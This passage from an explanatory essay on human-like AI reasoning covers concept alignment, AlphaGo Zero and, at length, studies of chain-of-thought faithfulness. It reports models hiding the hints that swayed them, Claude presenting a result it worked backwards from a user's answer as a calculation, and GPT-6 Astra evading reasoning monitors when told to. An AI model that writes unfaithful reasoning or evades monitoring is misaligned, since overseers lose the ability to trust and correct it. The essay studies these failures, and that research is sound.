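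The problem is general, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. Concept alignment means grouping cases under the same concepts as people do, which makes a system more likely to extend a rule as they would. Representational alignment is a match between the internal representations of two systems, as in the comparisons of models with brain scans. Researchers can also test for it without brain scans, by checking whether the pairs of items that people find most alike also produce the most similar activations in the model.

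However, a system can understand a value without acting on it. A swindler has to understand trust at least as well as the victim does. The hospital's system might recognize that the question about the car concerns a patient's privacy and answer anyway. People who share the concept of privacy also disagree about how to apply it, such as when a parent asks to see a 16-year-old's medical records.

A defender can reply that shared concepts are necessary but not sufficient, because a system can't reliably protect privacy if it can't recognize a breach. This is a good reply, but it supports only the weaker premise that a system without human concepts would probably extend human values badly. It doesn't show that a system with those concepts would extend the values well.

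The available evidence is also not directly about values. Xiao and colleagues used brain scans to adjust language models, and reported accuracy gains of up to 13 percentage points and some transfer from one type of deductive argument to another. But the tests were logic problems with right answers, so the gains don't show whether a model that is more like a brain would treat people better. A more direct experiment would take models that behaved equally well on the training cases but differed in how closely their concepts matched people's, then compare their decisions in unfamiliar moral cases.

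*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, argues that neuroscience can help by showing how biological systems implement "robust, safe, and aligned intelligence". Its recommendations include building shared tools and datasets, which would speed up neuroscience even if they did little for AI safety. It also says many of the approaches it evaluates are speculative and need significant advances in both fields.

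The premise mainly supports human values as a training target, with human concepts as a means to them. It also gives some support to making human psychological processes a target, since concepts are part of how people think. But a model could share people's concept of privacy without having their small working memory or their habit of giving up on hard puzzles.

### Premise 3: people work better with mistakes they can anticipate

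GPT-4 counted the letters in a list far more reliably when the answer was 30 than when it was 29. Someone who had watched it count 30 letters correctly would see no reason to check its count of 29, and with a human colleague that trust would be justified. Wang found that models wrote longer traces on failed attempts at the grid puzzles, so a user who took a long trace as a sign of careful work would also have been misled.

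But if a model makes the same mistakes as its user, the user is less likely to catch them. Suppose that a person and a model each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$$

of the questions, and comparing answers will reveal most of the errors. If they make the same errors on the same questions, both will be wrong on 10%, and comparing answers will reveal nothing. Training a model to be more human-like in its errors would move the pair towards the second figure.

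People can anticipate mistakes they don't make themselves. A mathematics teacher expects pupils to forget a carried digit and checks their work for it, even though she rarely forgets one herself. A model would be easier to work with if its users could recognize its mistakes in the same way. This is a reason to want predictable errors, but these errors need not be humanlike, because people can learn to predict systems that are nothing like them. People who use a spellchecker, for example, learn that it may miss "form" where they meant "from".

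Human-like errors still have the advantage of being familiar. What users learn about one model's quirks may not apply to the next, but if models made the kinds of mistakes people make, users could keep relying on a lifetime's experience of other people. This is a modest argument for copying some features of human psychology, and it is weaker if users can learn a new system's habits quickly.

Other features of human psychology could make a system worse to work with. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) warns that systems designed to model emotional processing or social cognition raise questions about manipulation. A system that can detect when a user is tired or flattered could use that to choose a better moment to bring up a problem or to sell something.

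### People are not reliably good

Even a perfect copy of human cognition wouldn't necessarily have good aims. People use the same abilities to plan a famine relief effort and a massacre. Some people feel little concern for others but can still reason well about means and ends. A developer who reproduced human memory, language and planning in a machine would still have to determine what the machine used them for.

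One reply is that values can't easily be separated from the way people think. Fairness and loyalty may depend on how people picture other minds, remember past favours and imagine themselves in someone else's place. If so, a system that thought in a very different way might only approximate them. This may be right, but it would make human thinking at most necessary for human values, not sufficient, since a swindler also thinks like a person and still treats people unfairly.

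A developer could also copy considerate people, or the particular mechanisms behind empathy and shame. But the developer would then be selecting for good values as well as human-likeness, and would first need a way to recognize those values.

Circumstances also help keep ordinary people decent. They live among others of roughly equal power who can object, refuse to cooperate or punish them. A system that ran in thousands of copies, or that could outwit everyone around it, might face much weaker checks. A faithful copy of a decent person might behave differently under those conditions, as some people have after gaining power. The aligned intelligence that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* refers to in biological systems is something people achieve only some of the time and with a good deal of help from their surroundings.

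This objection is strongest when the target is a human psychological process. It does not rule out human values as a target, if "values" means the standards people endorse on reflection rather than everything they do. The choice of target affects what data a developer should use. Someone who breaks a promise may still believe that people should keep their promises. A model trained to predict conduct, as Centaur was, would learn to predict the broken promise, whereas one trained on people's considered judgments could learn the standard. People's judgments conflict, so a developer would still have to decide whose to use.

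### Copied biases and missing steps

Training on human reasoning can pass on its faults. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as one reason to rely less on human-annotated reasoning traces, which are also difficult to produce in sufficient numbers. Language models already show the human tendency to accept a bad argument when its conclusion is believable. This also weakens the argument that human-like reasoning is easier to oversee, because an overseer with the same tendency may read a faulty step and approve it. Readers may find errors harder to notice in steps that come naturally to them, even though those steps are easier to follow.

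Developers can correct for human biases when a task has right answers. For example, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours the correct verdict on a syllogism even when most people would get it wrong. Moral questions have no comparable answer key. Most people care more about their own child than about a stranger's, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a bias or a value worth keeping. A developer who wants an AI to have human values without human biases has to take a side in such disputes.

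Written steps are also a flawed target because people leave out much of their thinking. *DeepSeek-R1* says the responses people write as training targets often omit reflection and verification. A model that learned only from polished solutions might therefore never see how the writer noticed a mistake. People are also unreliable when they explain their choices afterwards.

R1-Zero learned to write more of this material during reinforcement learning, without being given examples of it at that stage. DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in its traces and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. The words don't prove that the model was checking anything, but published solutions tend to lack this kind of text.

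Transcripts of people thinking aloud would supply some of what is missing, but they are scarce. Wurgaft and colleagues' large study yielded fewer than 5,000 usable ones, all from a single number game. DeepSeek used about 600,000 reasoning examples in a later round of fine-tuning for R1, which it collected by having a model generate answers and keeping the correct ones. For now, training on people's written steps mostly means training on finished explanations. That may be adequate for producing steps that people can check, but it is a poor way to reproduce a human psychological process.

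### The cost of human examples in Go

The best-known evidence that human examples can hold a system back comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo Lee, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict expert players' moves and then improved by reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started with random play and knew only the rules.

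AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and estimates how good each move is and who will win. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and it usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The program plays itself using this search, and training moves the network's estimates towards the moves the search selected and each game's actual winner. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

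That score exaggerates the effect of removing human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. They made two fairer comparisons.

Two experiments compared AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, with programs that learned from human games. The first used a network of the same design trained on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it was the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. In the second, a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and architecture, but also used human games and some hand-designed inputs.

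Yet AlphaGo Master had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. It first learned from human examples, and reinforcement learning then took it beyond human level. The human examples seem to have made it somewhat weaker, but a program that only imitated people would have had no such way to surpass them.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard human corner sequences before it came to prefer previously unknown variations. "Ladders", a capturing pattern, are one of the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. So it acquired some of the same knowledge as people by a different route.

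The result doesn't directly apply to human values. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can be rewarded for finding better moves than people do, but no such rule determines whether a model has found a better answer to a moral question. Nobody needed to check AlphaGo Zero's reasons for a move, either. The result is evidence against copying human play where outcomes are easy to score, but not against aiming for human values or for reasoning steps that people can check.

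### The cost of readable traces in language models

DeepSeek left human-style examples out of R1-Zero's reasoning training for a similar reason. Its researchers hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns "may limit model exploration", and argued that a model trained to replicate people's thought processes can't discover better ones that people don't use. But while AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, R1-Zero's base model had already learned from web pages and e-books, including many that contained reasoning and some with answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore tests only the effect of omitting human-style examples at one stage of training.

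DeepSeek published scores for R1-Zero, for an intermediate model fine-tuned on several thousand human-style traces, and for the finished R1:

| Test | R1-Zero | After human-style traces | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
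| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |

The human style may not explain the drop in mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. The intermediate model also lacked the reinforcement learning that R1-Zero had received, because DeepSeek fine-tuned it from the base model rather than from R1-Zero. Once it had its own reinforcement learning, most of the loss on AIME disappeared. The finished R1 still trails R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and on the science test, but it is well ahead on programming and following instructions. R1 also received other data and rewards, so the table can't isolate the effect of the human-style traces.

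DeepSeek isolated the effect of rewarding a model for keeping to one language by running reinforcement learning on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with and without that reward. The traces stayed consistent with the reward but increasingly mixed languages during training without it. At least for this small model, the more readable traces came with little loss in performance, which was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in programming.

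Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop in performance in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. The reasoning model they studied, QwQ-32B-Preview, mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to mathematics problems in Chinese. When they blocked all English words but allowed mathematical notation, its accuracy on those problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction raised its accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam.

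The result may differ from DeepSeek's because Li and colleagues removed English from a model that had learned to rely on it, whereas DeepSeek's model could adapt to the reward as it trained. The two experiments also used different models and tests, so they can't settle the matter.

Other studies have found that the effect depends on the task. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites research in which requiring models to use the language of the question lowered accuracy on reasoning-heavy problems but helped with culturally specific ones. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Korean. Models that reasoned only in Korean lost accuracy on reasoning tasks, and in most cases the best traces were mainly in English with the key terms kept in Korean.

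A trace in one language is easier for many people to read, but it isn't necessarily more like human thought. Bilingual people often switch languages for some of the same reasons models do. Li and colleagues give the example of a Chinese trace that uses the English word "undefined" for division by zero. One Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless", and another can suggest something that nobody has defined yet. Rewarding a single language would make this trace easier for someone who reads only Chinese to check, but less like the thinking of a bilingual mathematician.

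Developers can't have both in such a case, and the arguments for human-like reasoning favour the version that people can check. A slightly lower programming score may be worth accepting for a trace overseers can read. The same loss would be harder to justify for the sake of a human psychological process, because the premises about values and cooperation require only shared concepts and predictable mistakes.

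## Whether the written reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

An overseer who checks a model's reasoning by reading its trace needs the trace to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility and advised against having people judge faithfulness, since a reader who can't see the computation can only judge whether an explanation sounds right. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experiment. They plant a hint in a question and see whether it appears in the trace, change the trace and see whether the answer changes, or compare the trace with the model's activations.

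### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carry the 1, then add the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The model had actually run two calculations in parallel, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

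To find out how Claude reaches an answer, the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of its internal activity using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others. This produced only a hypothesis about Claude, so they tested it by changing features in Claude itself. In one test, Claude had to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

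Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation was wrong because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, while training gave it whatever internal procedure produced correct sums. Its errors might not have revealed that its method differed from its explanation. If its estimate had been 87 instead of 92, it would have answered 85, which is also what a person gets by forgetting to carry.

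Claude gave this explanation after answering, without having written a trace, much like the shoppers Nisbett and Wilson asked about stockings. If it had written out the carrying first, its answer might have depended on it. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a mismatch in working that came before an answer. Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly, so it worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the working changed to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude did take the root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

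These cases show that a model can misdescribe its own computation, but they can't show how often it does. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes.

### Planting a hint in the question

A hint test takes much less effort, so researchers can run it on thousands of questions. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced it for models prompted to write out their steps. Features of the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, changed the models' answers without appearing in the written steps. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of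 the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the option it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace showed the model relying on the hint. Young also used a second method, which searched for key phrases and referred unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table covers the five hints that consisted of added text:

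| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
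| Someone found it by unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, by Claude's judgment, and a model's size hardly predicted its score.

The two methods' results differ most for the hint about the professor. The phrase search accepted any reference to what the professor believes, whereas Claude judged whether the trace relied on that belief. A model that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds could therefore pass the phrase search and fail Claude's test. The measured rate probably also depends on how the hint is worded. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice that of Chen and colleagues, and he suggests that this is partly because his hints were more explicit.

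Chance could also lower the scores. Young ran each question only once with each hint, and a model might have switched to the suggested option even without the hint. If that happened in 3% of cases, it would account for about 180 of the 650 changes in the first row. A trace that left out the hint in those cases would be accurate.

Other results suggest that whether a model acknowledges a hint depends on the type of model and the type of hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than ordinary language models do. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A harmful hint, which points to a wrong answer, may conflict with the rest of the model's working, making the model more likely to mention it.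 If so, tests that use only harmful hints could make traces look more complete than they are.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the trace. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. The simpler reading is that final answers are short and leave out most of the trace.

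### Planting a reason in the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the influence in the reasoning trace instead of the question. They asked three models for lists that almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the trace, written as the model's own thought, that gave a reason to leave that item out. For Einstein, the mild reason was that pseudoscientists had misused his name, and the extreme one was that he was human and the model hated humans. The model continued from there, and the researchers then asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

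| | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, mild reason | Gave the extreme reason when asked | Gave the mild reason when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted reason, the item appeared in over 99% of lists. Altering these traces therefore altered the answer. However, the lists had no single correct answer, and a model might be harder to mislead on a problem where it could notice that the inserted step was wrong.

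The explanations were much less reliable than the traces. The models usually offered a respectable reason instead of the inserted one, for example that they had wanted scientists from a range of fields. Some did repeat the inserted reason, so they evidently still had access to it. The figures may understate how often this happened, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question even when the item was still in the list. R1 dropped the item in only 56.4% of cases with a mild reason. If it gave that reason only in those cases, it did so in 63% of them ($35.3 / 56.4$). The same correction raises its figure for the extreme reason to only about 7%.

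People in the choice blindness experiments also explained choices they hadn't made, but they had no written record of the real reason in front of them. A user who wants to know how a reasoning model reached its answer should therefore read the trace, if available, before asking the model to explain its answer.

### Deleting and corrupting steps

Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested Claude models by cutting their written reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or rewording it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks, as it did in Bao and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5.

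Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried a simpler version on 16 recent models, removing one sentence of reasoning at a time and measuring how often the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed about 88% of the time, both when judging the sentiment of film reviews and when solving mathematical word problems. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it changed 40% of the time on the reviews and 91% on the mathematics. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.1% and 8.8%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, while models trained to reason by reinforcement learning tend to use what they write.

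The test does not fully support that conclusion. A model can often restore a missing step, so an answer that stays the same after a deletion may still depend on the reasoning as a whole. Someone doing a long multiplication, for example, can work out a missing line such as 4 × 17 = 68 from the question. A deletion could also change the answer simply because the gap confuses a model that would otherwise have answered without the steps. OpenAI withholds the raw traces of its commercial models, so for those models the deleted sentences presumably came from the visible response.

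Some of the data also look faulty. Kimi-K2.5 supposedly judged only 3% of film reviews correctly when it had to answer without written steps, and 0% when the instructions specified a format. With only two possible answers, guessing would get about half right. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompts and attribute the result to a real dependence on written steps. But a score of zero suggests that their scoring didn't recognize the form of the model's replies.

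In a comparison of invented tasks, three models relied more on their written steps when the clues in a review conflicted. When a review contained a single clue, deleting a step changed the answer 3% of the time for Claude Opus, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. When it contained conflicting clues, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", the figures rose to 35%, 28% and 30%.

Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for a similar difference inside a small model, Qwen 3-4B, while it decided whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful. They inserted flawed steps halfway through its reasoning traces and tracked the part of its activations that distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. In hard cases the flawed step had a lasting effect on this signal, while in easy cases the effect soon faded. But they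 had defined hard cases as those in which a flawed step made the model's answers worse. That definition nearly guarantees some lasting internal effect, so the result adds little independent evidence.

A model's answer can depend on a reasoning trace that is false. In Levy and colleagues' shifted list of Catalan numbers, changing one number would change those that follow, yet every number is wrong if taken at face value. Deletion and corruption tests show that a model uses its trace, but not that it uses the words in their ordinary sense. Whether readers can pick out the steps a model used is a separate question.

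### Detecting the answer before it appears in the trace

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares what a model has written so far with the answer it would already give. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions in three ways. It trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the model's final choice from its activations at any point in the trace. It also interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. Finally, it gave the unfinished trace to another language model and asked it to predict the first model's final answer.

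On easier questions, mostly from a general knowledge test called MMLU, the probes and the forced answers were well above chance from the start of the trace, when the model that read the text could not yet predict the answer. On one history question, the probe predicted an answer with high confidence before the reasoning model had finished processing the prompt, but the reasoning model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and considered each option several times. Goodfire calls this performative reasoning and says the word doesn't imply deception.

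On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. On these questions, the model formed its answer as it wrote out its reasoning. Smaller models distilled from R1 also used more of their traces on MMLU than R1 did, which fits the idea that written reasoning matters more when a question is hard for the model.

Much of the text R1 wrote on the easy questions was unnecessary for getting the answer. When Goodfire stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, R1 generated 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, it generated only 33% fewer tokens, with no loss of accuracy.

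The study is also relevant to the dispute over "aha". Responses in which the probe was highly confident contained half as many expressions such as "wait" and "aha" as the others, so these words are more common when the model is unsure. But individual uses didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't assume that "aha" marks the moment when the answer changed. In one question about Python programming, however, the model did move from option B to option C in its activations and its text at the same step.

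A probe can overstate how settled a model's answer is. Researchers might be able to predict the final choice from the activations while the model is still checking that choice and would drop it if the check failed. Forced answers partly meet this objection because the model itself produces them. All of this evidence also comes from questions with a few fixed options. A probe of this kind couldn't be used on an open-ended proof, which has no short list of possible answers.

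### Training on traces from the wrong problem

Kambhampati's laboratory has produced the most surprising evidence that a trace can help without its contents making sense. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

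$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$ and $h(n)$ is the distance from there to the goal if there were no walls. Each trace listed the cells A* considered and their costs, so a program could check every line.

A model trained on mazes and solutions alone solved 10.0% of new mazes. A model also trained on correct A* traces solved 79.9%. The researchers then gave each training maze a trace from a different maze but kept the correct solution. A model trained on these swapped traces solved 83.3%, even though none of the traces it wrote was a valid search of the maze it was given. Reinforcement learning raised the models trained on correct and swapped traces to 89.6% and 99.5%, respectively. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a model already trained on ordinary language.

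In mixtures of correct and swapped traces, accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces grew, then recovered when nearly all were swapped. The researchers suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. One possible reason is that a model can learn to ignore the content of traces that are always irrelevant and still benefit from the extra passes, but can't safely ignore it when some traces are informative.

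Even models trained on correct traces didn't always produce valid ones. When one such model solved mazes of the length it had trained on, 88% of its traces were valid, but for the longest mazes it solved, only 52% were. A single illegal move makes a trace invalid under this test, so many of the invalid traces may have been mostly sound, but the solutions can't have followed from them by the rules of A*.

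These experiments show that a model can learn to benefit from meaningless traces, but not that models trained on human language do. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, using five existing Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. They gave each model a trace and had it answer immediately. The model's own trace for the question raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points over no trace. Random tokens of the same length made little difference (−4 to +4 points). The effect of a trace from another question ranged from very harmful (−18) to slightly helpful (+3). When the tokens of the model's own trace were shuffled, the gain was at most 11 points.

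The content and order of the words therefore mattered for these models. Part of the benefit may have come from traces that ended by stating an answer, which the model only had to copy. Consistent with this, the gains were largest in the last 40% of the trace, but accuracy had already been rising before then. The two studies are compatible because relying on the content of traces helps a model during training only if that content is relevant.

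### Can a trace count as an explanation?

Kambhampati and colleagues use experiments like the maze study to argue that people should stop reading traces as thinking. They accept research into why the tokens help the model, but they object to treating the text as a way for users to see how the model reached its answer, which they say creates false confidence in that answer. In their view, researchers should have expected that traces can be unfaithful, and the surprise at Chen and colleagues' results shows how strongly the word "reasoning" shapes expectations.

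Fazl Barez and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, also argue that a trace doesn't explain an answer merely because it lists steps towards it. They point out that these networks do much of their work in parallel, while a trace presents one step after another. In Claude's sum, for example, separate calculations running at the same time produced the estimate and the last digit, and any account of the sum as a single series of steps would leave that out.

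Leaving something out of a trace is different from getting it wrong. Suppose a model compares four answers to a biology question and reports the comparison accurately, but doesn't mention that a professor's opinion settled the choice. Its trace would count as unfaithful on a hint test, although everything in it is true. The 2025 paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* defends traces in this way. A score of 39% on a hint test therefore doesn't mean that 61% of traces are false. But an incomplete account can mislead as badly as a false one, as when a referee justifies a penalty by the rules and leaves out a bribe. The paper's defence doesn't cover the cosine example, where Claude presented a number it had worked out backwards as the result of a calculation.

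Defenders of traces also point out that the worst failures come from easy problems. Claude could add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, and R1 could recall most of its general knowledge answers. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that models have to write out long reasoning. Goodfire's results on science questions and the reviews with conflicting clues also support that argument, which is the strongest reason to expect traces to be informative about complicated plans. It doesn't apply to a decision that takes a single step, such as adopting the professor's answer, even when the question itself is hard.

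A trace could also be useful without being fully faithful. Claude's account of carrying was false, but someone who believed it would correctly predict Claude's answer to 47 + 38. METR, which evaluates AI models, takes this approach in its 2025 analysis *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. For monitoring, a trace only has to contain enough to reveal the behaviour an overseer cares about, even if it leaves out parts of the computation. In Young's study, a reader of the traces would have learned of the hint in about 70% of the cases where it changed the answer, by Claude's count. Because many traces are available, that rate is high enough to find out that a model tends to follow hints, but it is too low to rule out a hint's influence on any particular answer.

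This defence treats traces as evidence about behaviour but no longer claims that they explain it. Kambhampati and colleagues could accept much of this defence, since they object to readers taking the traces literally. The remaining disagreement is about how long traces will stay informative as models change.

### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

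Those findings come largely from tests in which Astra was told to hide what it was doing, so they show what it can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and found no evidence that Astra conceals coded reasoning in ordinary text. The company therefore thinks the risk may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning, where earlier studies also found traces least informative. It still takes the decline seriously and says developers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its trace.

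Astra's design has raised a further concern. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses looped Transformers, in which the text can pass through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. The model can therefore do more computation between written words, which weakens the argument that it must write its reasoning down. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping traces monitorable.

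## What readers take from written reasoning

A reasoning trace can convince people whether or not it is faithful, so tests on models can't show what readers take from it. Researchers have therefore studied whether readers can tell which steps influenced the model, whether a trace helps them judge an answer, and which traces they rate highly.

### Finding the step that mattered

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) measured which earlier sentences in a reasoning trace influenced a later one. The three researchers, who also worked on *State over Tokens*, had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 easy problems from GSM8K and split each trace into sentences. They then deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model generate the later sentence again. The model always picked the most probable token, so only the deletion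 could change the result. A second language model scored how close the new sentence was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 10. A score of 2 or less counted as influence, and a score of 8 or more counted as no influence.

Eighty graduates then answered 50 questions each. Every question marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target sentence. As a hint, participants also saw the sentence the model wrote when that influential sentence was missing. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A background in science or technology made no significant difference, and neither did familiarity with AI or spending longer on a question. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

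The average combines very different scores for the models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's traces but 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. A score below chance suggests that they had a consistent but wrong idea of how the trace worked. But the test had only about 25 questions per model, so the choice of questions could explain some of the difference.

For example, one test question uses a problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model next wrote a question about what to find first. An earlier sentence that gives the sprint length is the more obvious choice, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the problem also gives the number.

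A reader who chose the sentence about 60 metres had a sensible view of what supports the target. The deletion test marks that choice as wrong, and it counts filler as influential if removing the filler changes what the model writes next. The 29% is therefore good evidence that people can't predict how a model will react to a missing sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its final answer.

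Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect on the final answer instead. They stopped a model at every step of its trace and had it finish 50 times from there. If $V_t$ is the share of these completions that reach the original answer when the model continues from just before step $t$, the importance of that step is

$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

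In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking sentences suggesting that it had made a mistake. The share didn't change after the one about the problem setup, but it rose from about 52% to 94% after the one about the coordinates of point A, where the model found a sign error.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The main test used traces from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, working on mathematics problems. Only about 2% of its steps clearly changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. The judges were scored on a scale where guessing gets about 0.02 and a perfect ranking gets 1, but noise in the measurements would limit even an ideal judge to roughly 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of what was achievable.

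Fine-tuning the judges on measured examples helped mainly when the model's answer was wrong. The fine-tuned judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that led to wrong answers and at most 0.10 on traces that led to correct ones. Du and colleagues suggest that traces with wrong answers may be easier to judge because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

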